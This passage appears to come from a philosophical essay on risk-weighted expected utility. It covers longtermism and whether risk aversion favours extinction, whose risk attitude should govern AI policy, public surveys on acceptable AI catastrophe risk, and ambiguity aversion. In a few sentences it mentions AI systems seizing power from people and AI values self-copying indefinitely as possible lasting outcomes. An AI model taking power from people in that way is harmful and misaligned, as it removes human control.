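The ratio of 100 to 1 may be too optimistic. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, grant William MacAskill's point that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. But they reply that harming is easier than benefiting in practice, so the unintended effects of people's actions are more likely to be bad. If this reduced the ratio to 10 to 1 by making misery more likely, an exponent of 1.2 would be enough. If it reduced the ratio below 1 to 1, expected utility theory would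 favour extinction too.

*Choosing a future for humanity* (Cardiff University, 2021) gives an earlier sketch of the argument with just three outcomes: painless extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. A gift to the Fund raises the chance of the happy future by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of the miserable one by 0.0001. A gift to the Foundation lowers both chances by 0.0001 percentage points. The sketch concludes that even slightly risk-averse people should choose the Foundation, but this depends on the starting probabilities of the three futures, which it doesn't state. If each were one third, the Foundation would rank above the Fund only for exponents above about 1.58.

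### Pettigrew's tests of the model

Pettigrew varies several of his inputs. If k is at least 1.5, the order stays the same whether the starting probability of extinction is his own 1%, the 2% that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in 2022, or Toby Ord's one in six. A higher chance of extinction makes the happy future even less likely, so REU discounts it even more. The order also stays the same when the size of the donation's effect varies from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

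Pettigrew concludes that someone with only a range of probabilities should reach the same verdict, because every probability in the range supports it. This is true for the probability of extinction, but not for the probability of a billion years of misery, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. For k = 1.5, a 1 in 10 million chance of misery favours the Foundation, while a 1 in 100 million chance favours the Fund.

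The value of the happy future matters more. That future might contain art, science and philosophy that are good in themselves, apart from the pleasure they bring, while the miserable future contains no corresponding bads. Pettigrew finds that for k = 1.5 the Foundation remains the better option unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5, and for k = 1.6 by more than about 8.5. He seems to have read these figures off a graph, and the exact values are 2.9 and 9.0. For k = 2 the factor is about 900, so a small change in risk aversion can outweigh a very large change in value.

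He is less impressed by other attempts to add value to survival:

- Counting animals and digital minds adds happiness to the best future and suffering to the worst. Multiplying every utility by the same factor changes nothing, and past progress offers little comfort here, because the welfare of livestock has fallen while their numbers have grown.
- Some people think that the existence of intelligent beings is good however they live. Pettigrew answers that we value such beings for what they can do, such as loving one another or making art, and that in the miserable future they never do it.
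- Most people want humanity to continue, and earlier generations made sacrifices in the hope that it would. But what they want, or wanted, is a future that is good on balance. A miserable one would disappoint them.

Pettigrew also considers a case in which both charities spend part of the money on improving the future, as well as on changing the chance that there is one. In his formula, the improvement roughly doubles the chance of the happy future and cuts the chance of misery to about 1/n of what it was. For k = 1.5, the Fund moves ahead almost as soon as n exceeds 1. For k = 1.7, the Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and for k = 2 it is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew infers that the improvement would have to be dramatic to put the Fund ahead for someone with k = 2. However, the Foundation's lead for k = 2 ends at n = 9.8, and at n = 12 the Fund is ahead for every exponent from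 1 to 10.

The limit comes from the value of the middling future, which none of these tests varies. Pettigrew sets it at 10¹¹ units, equivalent to ten billion people living extremely well for ten years. If the middling future lasts for a billion years with the same population, an average year of life in it is one hundred-millionth as good as a year in the happy future. Raising the total to 7 × 10¹¹ puts the Fund ahead for k = 1.5, and raising it to 1.2 × 10¹² does so for every exponent up to 10. An average year would then be about one eight-millionth as good as one in the happy future, which still seems a low estimate for a life worth living.

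Lowering the value has an equally large effect. If the average year were worse than not existing by one part in 100,000 of the scale, the middling future would be worth −10¹⁴ units. At about this point, the Fund stops being the better option even under expected utility theory. The conclusion about extinction therefore depends less on the exponent than on whether an ordinary human future is good on balance. Pettigrew's figure is so close to zero that a tiny change in either direction can reverse the result.

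### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make two objections that apply even if Pettigrew's numbers are right. One is that extinction is a poor way to avoid misery. A donor could instead work against the things that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. However much the probability of misery is reduced, it is better to shift that probability to the middling or happy future than to extinction. This holds for every attitude to risk, because the first option stochastically dominates the second.

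In this model, extinction is an inefficient way to reduce the risk of a miserable future. The Foundation lowers the chance of every surviving future by the same proportion, so cutting the risk of misery by 1% also cuts the chances of the happy and middling futures by 1%. To halve the risk of misery, it would have to raise the chance of extinction from 1% to about 50%. Pettigrew's donation lowers the chance of misery by one part in 100,000. For k = 1.5, this is worth about 15 million units, but the reduced chances of happy and middling futures offset about 6 million of that. A charity that achieved the same reduction by preventing tyranny would avoid this loss, so it could do as much good as the Foundation with a reduction only 60% as large.

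Dominance does not settle which charity achieves more with a given sum, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say only that direct work might be more effective. Someone could reply that threats such as totalitarianism may return even after people defeat them repeatedly, while extinction removes them for good. Persson and Savulescu's point that harm is easier than benefit could also support this reply, since destroying a civilisation may be easier than keeping it free for a billion years. But direct work would help people alive now and would have many supporters.

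### Whether a quiet end is possible

Their other objection is that trying to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. The Foundation's painless end would require everyone to stop having children, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail. The other routes to extinction involve war, environmental collapse or dangerous AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world, with fewer resources, less cooperation between countries, or AI systems that have taken power from people without killing them.

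A very small added chance of lasting misery is enough to reverse Pettigrew's result. With his figures and k = 1.5, the Foundation loses its whole advantage if it adds one chance of lasting misery for every 17 million chances of extinction it adds. For much higher exponents, the ratio is still about one to 11 million. No real attempt to end humanity could avoid lasting misery so reliably, and a risk-averse person should be especially worried about what happens if the attempt fails. This seems to be a decisive objection to acting on the argument, though it doesn't affect the theoretical result.

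Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they deny that those are our only options.

### The case of the second planet

They also describe a case in which REU gives odd advice about waiting. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100. An extinct planet is worth 0. For someone with k = 2, leaving one planet to its fate is worth

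−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

so they would rather that neither planet had a civilisation.

Humanity can end now, or it can first wait to see whether it becomes able to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. There is an even chance that it will. Ending now does nothing about the other planet and is worth −2. Waiting has an REU of −15.5, even though it may allow humanity to prevent a gamble that this person considers not worth taking. Waiting halves the probability of the utopia from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight from 49% to about 12%. It also halves the probability of the dystopia from 30% to 15%, but this only cuts its weight from 51% to about 28%.

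This is another failure of Betweenness, since an even chance of something worth 0 or something worth −2 is worth less than either outcome. A resolute person could avoid the loss by waiting and planning to leave the other planet alone. The case also weakens a common argument that delaying extinction would give humanity time to learn more and to prevent harm elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon REU.

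Pettigrew's conclusion might itself be a reason to abandon REU. Much of the theory's appeal is that it permits choices that seem reasonable, and very few people would think it reasonable to hasten extinction because of a 1 in 10 million chance of misery. But expected utility theory also has consequences in this model that are hard to accept. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about 100 million years of excellent life, while saving a million young children adds about 70 million years of ordinary life. Expected utility theory would therefore require a donor who could do only one of these to let the children die. The problem may come from adding up happiness over a billion years, which both theories do here, rather than from how they treat risk.

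### What a risk-averse longtermist could fund

The objection may undermine the special priority of preventing extinction without refuting longtermism. Greaves and colleagues, in their 2021 chapter, accept that extinction would be the lesser evil if future lives were bad overall. They reply that extinction is only one of several persistent states, conditions that tend to last once they begin. The values of powerful AI systems could be another, because the systems might have great influence and copy themselves indefinitely. Someone who is pessimistic about the future, or gives suffering more weight than happiness, can still try to make the future better.

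The objection is a bigger problem for the argument in the previous section. A person who thinks that some possible futures are worse than extinction cannot infer from risk aversion alone that preventing extinction deserves more priority, or even that it does any good. They also need to consider how each way of preventing it would affect the chance of those worse futures. With Pettigrew's numbers and k = 1.5, preventing extinction becomes worthwhile again if it also lowers the probability of misery by one 17-millionth as much as it lowers the probability of extinction. A treaty against biological weapons might build trust between governments and make a lasting tyranny less likely. A worldwide surveillance system might prevent just as many pandemics but give a future dictator the means to stay in power. A risk-averse person who ranks misery below extinction could support the treaty and oppose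 the surveillance, although both reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount.

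## Whose attitude to risk should govern choices for everyone

A minister who chooses between the treaty and the surveillance system chooses for everyone, including people who would weigh the worst case differently. If several attitudes to risk are rational, the minister must pick one. The minister could use their own, as they would in private life, or an average of the attitudes of everyone affected. They could also default to caution, on the grounds that nobody should face a danger they might reasonably have refused.

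### Buchak's Risk Principle

Buchak defends defaulting to caution when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. Mogensen (2022) retells her example in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

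Her Risk Principle generalises this. When we decide for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason".

The last phrase matters because Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes from reasonable ones. A rational attitude only has to be consistent, while a reasonable one must also meet some standard of good sense. Someone with k = 100 could be consistent, but few people would call that much caution reasonable. Buchak doesn't fix an exact limit, but suggests that giving the worse half of the possible results five times the weight of the better half is close to it. An even chance then has a weight of one sixth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. Someone at this limit would value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 17 units.

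Buchak defends defaulting to caution, rather than to the most common attitude, by contrasting risk with taste. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even though many prefer vanilla. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a gamble, she thinks the majority's willingness is not a strong enough reason to take it on an acquaintance's behalf.

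She applies the same reasoning to future generations. Because we cannot know the risk attitudes of people not yet born, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant. She defends precautionary climate policies on this basis.

### Extra weight for the cautious

Pettigrew agrees with part of this. In his case of the roped climbers, the leader knows that five would go on and three would turn back, but has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back anyway.

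He still finds Buchak's principle too strict, for several reasons:

- We often have good evidence about a person's attitude without knowing it for certain. The principle would forbid a gamble if there were a one in a million chance that the person would refuse it. Pettigrew thinks that even that one person could not fault us for following strong evidence.
- It can be perfectly reasonable to be so cautious that one opposes nuclear power, yet a government may still build nuclear power stations if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.
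- Caution deserves no special weight when nothing bad can happen. Someone planning a holiday for two may choose Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is sure to be very good, even if their companion is risk-averse.

Pettigrew's revised principle therefore applies only to decisions that might cause harm. The decider combines the attitudes of the people affected, in line with the evidence about them, and gives extra weight to the more cautious. One way to do this is to take a weighted average of their risk functions,

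r(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + λ₂r₂(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p),

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people.

Pettigrew does not say how much extra weight caution should have, and his case depends on it. Suppose the party has a 90% chance of reaching the summit (utility 100) and a 10% chance of a fall (utility 0), and turning back has utility 80. Five climbers with k = 1 value going on at 90, and three with k = 3 value it at 72.9. If all eight count equally, the average is 83.6, so the party should climb. The leader should turn back only if each cautious climber counts for at least 2.35 times as much as each of the others.

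Pettigrew relies on this principle when he extends his argument about extinction to donors who are not cautious themselves. Most people seem to be risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true of future populations.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climbing case is more naturally explained by a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. One of their examples is a patient who has agreed to a risky operation that is beneficial on average. Operating seems permissible even if the surgeon knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk, but they think Pettigrew's principle would forbid it because the patient might be cautious. Pettigrew could answer that the patient's agreement is evidence of that attitude. It also seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of the equivalent in cash. A duty about harm already allows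 this, whereas Pettigrew needs a special exception for harmless gambles. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty explains these judgements better, not that it exists.

On Pettigrew's principle, a dangerous AI project would be permissible if the public were sufficiently willing to take risks, but on the consent view, people would have to agree to the project itself.

But consent gives less guidance when every option might cause harm. In Buchak's case, either treatment could leave the acquaintance in pain, and they have agreed to neither. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, since people also face deadly dangers if nobody builds superintelligence. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the status quo as safe. It is less helpful about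 who should decide, because an AI developer, unlike a heart patient, chooses for everyone.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object that the cautious default gives more weight to complaints that we took too much risk than to complaints that we took too little. Buchak concedes that only our intuitions about cases support this asymmetry. A more even-handed decision-maker could use the average of all reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude supports that ranking.

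### When everyone prefers the other policy

Buchak treats a person's attitude to risk as a judgement about how to pursue their goals. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to other people's attitudes if they are only that and have no bearing on what is good for those people, unless we are their legal proxy or elected representative. This exception would cover a minister but not the head of an AI company.

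If risk attitudes do reflect what is good for people, there is another problem. Suppose a policy will affect only Ann and Bob, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe the benefits only as small or large, but the example works if a small benefit is worth 1 and a large one is worth 5.

| Policy and person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
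| First policy, Bob | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second policy, Ann | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second policy, Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.9805. Bob values the first at 0.0005 and the second at 0.0004. Both prefer the first policy, for the same reasons people give the usual answers to the Allais problem. But in every column, the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial official should not care about that difference, and would find it hard to justify imposing even a small burden on a third party to secure the first policy.

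If REU permits preferences like Ann's and Bob's, the official must give up one of three plausible claims: that risk attitudes reflect people's interests, that a policy in everyone's interest is better, or that policies with the same chances of the same patterns of benefits are equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would give up the first claim, which would remove one reason for consulting people's attitudes to risk.

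Under the principle called ex ante Pareto, we should never choose an option if everyone affected prefers another before the outcome is known. Pettigrew accepts that his view violates this principle. In his example, a risk-neutral person and a slightly cautious one, with k = 1.4, face a fair coin. The first option gives the risk-neutral person a gamble that gains 12 on heads and loses 8 on tails, and gives the cautious person nothing. The second gives the cautious person the gamble and the risk-neutral person 1 unit. Both prefer the first option, because the risk-neutral person values the gamble at 2, which is more than 1, and the cautious person values it at −0.42, which is less than nothing. Pettigrew's view still favours the second option, because its total is higher on both heads (13 against 12) and tails (−7 against −8).

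Pettigrew answers that this conflict is not unique to REU. Anyone who wants the highest total, including an expected utility maximiser, must choose the alternative, because it is better however the coin lands. He attributes the conflict to differences in people's attitudes to risk, and thinks we cannot call an attitude irrational just because it leads to such cases. This is a good reply to expected utility theorists who add up welfare, but a weaker defence of a principle meant to respect the people affected.

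Mogensen develops that complaint. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have k = 2, can have 5 units of welfare each for certain, or let a coin decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. If we add up their welfare in each outcome and then apply the risk function to the total, we should toss the coin, because the total is 11 however it lands and 10 without it. If we instead apply the risk function to each person's own prospects and then add the results, we should not toss it, because the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, or 5.5 together. Pettigrew's principle applies the risk function to totals, so it favours a coin toss that both of them would refuse. Mogensen argues that respect for their attitudes requires us to start from each person's own prospects.

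In a 2023 reply, Pettigrew said that we must justify to people our choice of risk function, not the resulting policy. Morality fixes the utilities and evidence fixes the probabilities, but many risk functions are reasonable, so the people affected should have a say in which one we use. Mogensen (2024), in the published version of his paper, responds that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to give them that say. He also describes a case, structured like Ann and Bob's, in which both policies produce the same total whatever happens. Every risk function then permits either policy, so an official who imposed the unpopular one could not claim that people's caution had shaped the decision. The official could use unanimous preference to break the tie, but the conflict would return if the unpopular policy produced a slightly higher total.

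### People who may never exist

Large policies affect who will be born as well as how well people live. Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzles the non-identity problem, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh extend it to risk. In one of their cases, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure to be satisfied, but would grow up to love risk.

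Suppose a very happy life is worth 100, a very unhappy one 0 and a satisfied one 50. The earlier child, with k = 2, would value the gamble at 25 and think the mother should have waited. The later child, with k = 0.5, would value it at 71 and think she should have taken it. If she must use the attitude of the child she actually has, she chooses wrongly either way.

She could instead judge each option by the attitude of the child who would exist if she chose it. The earlier child's prospects are then worth 25 and the later child's 50, so she should wait. But this method fails in another case. A couple are choosing between a quiet suburb and a hectic city. Wherever they live, their child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, but life in the suburb is slightly better either way. A child in the suburb would become cautious and a child in the city would become bold. If the suburb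 adds 5 units, it is worth 30 by the cautious child's attitude, while the city is worth 71 by the bold child's. By this method, the couple should choose the city, even though it offers the same chances of slightly worse lives. Similarly, an AI policy that made future people fond of risk would seem better for that reason alone.

Mogensen's objection applies even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. To calculate the REU of a person's prospects, we need to know how well off they would be in every possible outcome, but they have no welfare level in outcomes where they never exist. We could count non-existence as zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that non-existent people have a welfare level, any more than they have a height. We could also count only people who are certain to exist, but then respecting people's attitudes to risk would have little bearing on choices about the distant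 future.

A more complicated method groups the outcomes by who exists in them. It values each possible population by adding up the REU of its members' prospects, given that this population exists, and then applies the risk function to those values. Mogensen tests it on a case with three equally likely outcomes, in which everyone has k = 2:

| Person | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
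| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, first policy | 0 | 0 | does not exist |
| Csaba, second policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second policy differs from the first only by adding a life worth living for Csaba in outcome 3, but the method values the second at 4.56 and the first at 6.67. Under the first policy, each outcome has a different population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. Under the second, outcomes 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method treats them as a single gamble. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5 for each of them, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or nothing, which is worth 0.25. The gamble is therefore worth 5.25, although the total is at least 10 in both outcomes.

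Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. This undermines arguments that rely on the presumed caution of future generations, but not the claims of the roughly eight billion people alive today, who exist whatever anyone decides about AI. When a choice might kill them within a few decades, decision-makers could take account of their attitudes without solving the problem of future people.

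### Leaders who are bolder than the public

A few company heads and officials make many of the most important decisions about AI, and they may be less cautious than the people they put at risk. Suppose a leader is risk-neutral, as is half of the public, while the other half has the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable (k ≈ 2.6). If the loss from a catastrophe is nine times the gain from success, and the status quo is safe, the highest acceptable risk depends on whose attitude the leader uses:

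| Attitude used | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| The leader's own | 10% |
| Equal average of the public | 5.8% |
| Average that counts each cautious person three times | 4.7% |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude | 4.0% |

If a leader agrees with the median AI researcher that the risk is 5%, the decision depends on whether cautious people should count for more than others. If the leader puts the risk at 2% or at 16%, the choice among these attitudes doesn't change the decision.

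We can't tell how bold the leaders are from their behaviour. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI have kept developing AI despite putting the risk at roughly 10% or more. With the values in the table, even a risk-neutral person would refuse a risk above 10%. But these leaders may expect a much larger gain, think the status quo is dangerous, or believe that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies have since called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

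### How much AI risk the public accepts

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

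Risk aversion alone is unlikely to explain the refusals. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would need an exponent above 40 to turn down 20 extra years of life that came with a 1% risk of catastrophe, assuming they care only about the length of their own life and expect a catastrophe to kill them. The people who refused may care about others and about future generations, doubt that the benefits would arrive, or object to anyone imposing such a risk. People could also support the ten-year delay without being risk-averse, because it would remove nine tenths of the danger.

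In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel calculates that expert forecasts imply a risk at least 4,000 times higher. That ratio depends on how one converts a chance of catastrophe by 2100 into a figure comparable with flying. Some respondents may also have been thinking of everyday AI products.

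American pollsters ask more about worry and policy than about what odds of catastrophe people would accept. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival.

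However, most Americans do not seem to want to avoid the risk whatever they must give up. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI. 66% preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban, and 63% preferred a ban to no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

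People's stated fears are also a poor guide to what they would give up. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

None of these results measures a risk function, which is what Pettigrew's principle requires, because people's answers also reflect their probabilities and values.

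Other industries avoid this difficulty by setting a numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites US aviation guidance, which limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the UK's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which trigger safety measures when a system reaches a certain level of ability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should help decide acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has taken the regulatory action this requires. A limit that people had debated and voted on would come closer to consent than any average of their risk functions, although the minority who voted against it would still face the risk.

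## Aversion to making no difference and to unknown probabilities

So far, risk aversion has meant giving extra weight to bad states of the world. Donors and officials who call themselves risk-averse often mean something else, such as not wanting to spend money or a career on work that achieves nothing, or not wanting to rely on probabilities that nobody can check. Both attitudes can count against work to prevent extinction, which aversion to bad states often supports.

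### The risk of achieving nothing

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would reduce the world's utility from 100 to 0. A donor can fund a prevention programme that would stop one in five such catastrophes, or a health programme that adds 1 unit whatever else happens. The table gives the world's utility in each case, with the difference the donor makes in brackets.

| Option | Catastrophe that nobody can stop (4%) | Catastrophe that the programme would stop (1%) | No catastrophe (95%) |
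|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fund prevention | 0 (+0) | 100 (+100) | 100 (+0) |
| Fund health | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) | 101 (+1) |

Each programme adds 1 unit of expected utility. If the donor has the risk function r(p) = p² and applies it to the state of the world, prevention adds 1.91 units and the health programme adds 1, so prevention is better. If the donor applies the same function to the numbers in brackets, prevention is worth 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 units, while the health programme is still worth 1. The bad case is now that the donation changes nothing, which has a 99% chance of happening if the donor funds prevention and no chance if the donor funds the health programme.

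Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this second attitude difference-making risk aversion. They describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give and believes reducing extinction risk does the most good on average. The chance that her own gift decides whether humanity survives may be one in a trillion trillion. If she applied her risk function to the difference she makes, even an exponent of 1.1 would lead her to value the gift at only 0.4% of its expected value. If she applied the function to the state of the world instead, the same exponent could raise the value of prevention by at most 10%.

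Aversion to making no difference also explains why many people split their donations. If each of two charities has an independent 50% chance of doing no good, giving to both cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%.

### The conflict with benevolence

Greaves and colleagues define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. They argue that difference-making risk aversion fails this test, though they do not call it immoral. In one of their examples, the state of the world depends on a fair coin and on which of two gifts a donor makes:

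| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First gift | 20 | 10 |
| Second gift | 10 | 30 |

The first gift leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20 units, and the second with an even chance of 10 or 30. The second stochastically dominates the first, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose it. But the first gift adds 10 units however the coin lands, while the second adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to these differences values the first gift at 10 and the second at 7.5, and so chooses the first, which is worse. The donor has ignored that the second gift helps most on tails, when the world would otherwise be worse off.

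A related problem arises when several people have this attitude. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm as bad as losing half a life, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If one risky project fails, the other succeeds. With k = 2, each person values the safe project at 1.5 lives and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project and together do the equivalent of saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four for certain.

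This second argument is less secure, because people who care only about the world can also defeat each other's aims if their risk exponents differ. Greaves and colleagues give an example in which a risk-averse person and a risk-neutral one each make the choice that looks better to them whatever the other does. Together they save fewer lives than if both had chosen differently, however a coin lands. Perhaps benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, which would contradict Buchak's view that many are reasonable. Or perhaps the two have failed to coordinate their attitudes, as people sometimes fail to coordinate their beliefs. The first argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

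Someone might defend difference-making risk aversion by appealing to the wish for a meaningful life. Greaves and colleagues answer that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it makes little sense to seek it through preferences that work against benevolence.

A better reply is that the attitude need not be about oneself. Suppose a foundation moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to the welfare of farmed insects, which it thinks have a 1% chance of being able to feel anything. An onlooker could object that the money will almost certainly do no good, without caring whose money it is. Similarly, a community might want its combined efforts to achieve something. If Rio and Renzo judged their projects together, they would see that the two risky ones are certain to save four lives between them. A community also has less reason than Evie to avoid work on extinction, because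 all prevention work combined is much more likely to make a difference than a single gift of $1,000.

This reply answers the charge of vanity and the problem of Rio and Renzo. It does not answer the argument from dominance, because a community that considered only the difference it made would still choose the first gift over the second.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces the distinction between known and unknown probabilities back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Savage's version of expected utility theory removes the distinction because it assumes people act as if they assign a single probability to every event. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged this assumption with a set of thought experiments.

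In the best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) cannot explain them either, because it always gives a higher probability of the same prize a higher weight. These people seem to prefer bets whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 in the first choice and 60 in 90 in the second.

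One way to model this preference is a rule called α-maximin. Instead of a single probability for each event, the agent has a set of probabilities that they consider reasonable. They work out an option's expected utility with each, and then combine the highest and lowest results:

value = α × (highest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected utility).

In this version, which Buchak uses, someone with α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse, and someone with α = 0 considers only the lowest figure. (Greaves and colleagues attach α to the lowest figure instead, so their scale runs the other way.)

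If Sheila, the birdwatcher, thinks the chance of seeing 100 species at Leighton Moss is between 30% and 70% and has α = 0.25, she values the trip at 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40 species, so she chooses the certain 49 at Shapwick Heath. She would do the same for any α below 0.475.

If Sheila is also risk-avoidant, she calculates the REU for each probability and combines the highest and lowest. With k = 2, these are 49 and 9, and Leighton Moss is worth only 19 species to her.

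### Sure benefits against uncertain insurance

Buchak compares three programmes: one that brings a small, steady benefit, insurance against a catastrophe, and a lottery ticket. She finds that a risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance to the steady benefit, and that ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect. Researchers can test malaria nets in trials, but not a campaign against nuclear war. If the insurance might lower the risk by 0 to 2 percentage points, an ambiguity-averse donor gives more weight to the possibility that it does nothing, and prefers the steady benefit. They also prefer the steady benefit to a lottery ticket with an equally uncertain effect, and are indifferent between the ticket and the insurance.

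Someone who is both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse may therefore choose either option. The table shows how high α must be for the donor to choose the insurance, using Buchak's utilities and again a 5% chance each for the very good and very bad events.

| Possible reduction in risk | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points | 0.50 | 0.02 | any α |
| 0 to 2 percentage points | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
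| −1 to 3 percentage points | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the first row, almost any donor with k = 2 chooses the insurance, however much they dislike ambiguity. In the last row, the programme might raise the risk by a point, so a donor with k = 2 and α = 0.3 would choose the steady benefit. The same donor would choose the insurance if the programme would at worst have no effect.

### Ambiguity about AI

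These calculations assume that the world is free of ambiguity until the donor acts. This is false for AI, since expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty. Greaves and colleagues point out that when the danger itself is ambiguous, reducing it may make the world less ambiguous.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 2% and 10%, a catastrophe has a utility of −100, and a safety policy would halve the risk whatever it is. Someone with α = 0.25 values the world at −8 without the policy and −4 with it, so the policy is worth 4 units. It is worth only 3 to someone with α = 0.5. Aversion to ambiguity about the world therefore makes the policy more attractive. But the difference the policy makes is also ambiguous, since it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 units. If the first person applies α-maximin to that difference instead, the policy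 is worth only 2 units.

Policies may also have uncertain effects. A strict rule might cut the risk by 80%, or raise it by 10% by giving the lead to a less careful developer. The risk would then be between 0.4% and 11%. Someone with α = 0.5 should support the rule, while someone with α = 0.25 should narrowly oppose it. Ambiguity aversion can therefore be a reason for or against regulation.

Aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution can also lead to a worse result for a group, as Greaves and colleagues show with an example. Two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red. Each can choose an urn that is half black, where a winning bet saves 10 lives, or an urn of unknown mix, where it saves slightly more. If both choose the second urn, one of them is certain to win, and they save the larger number. But if each dislikes ambiguity in the number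 they personally save, both will choose the first urn.

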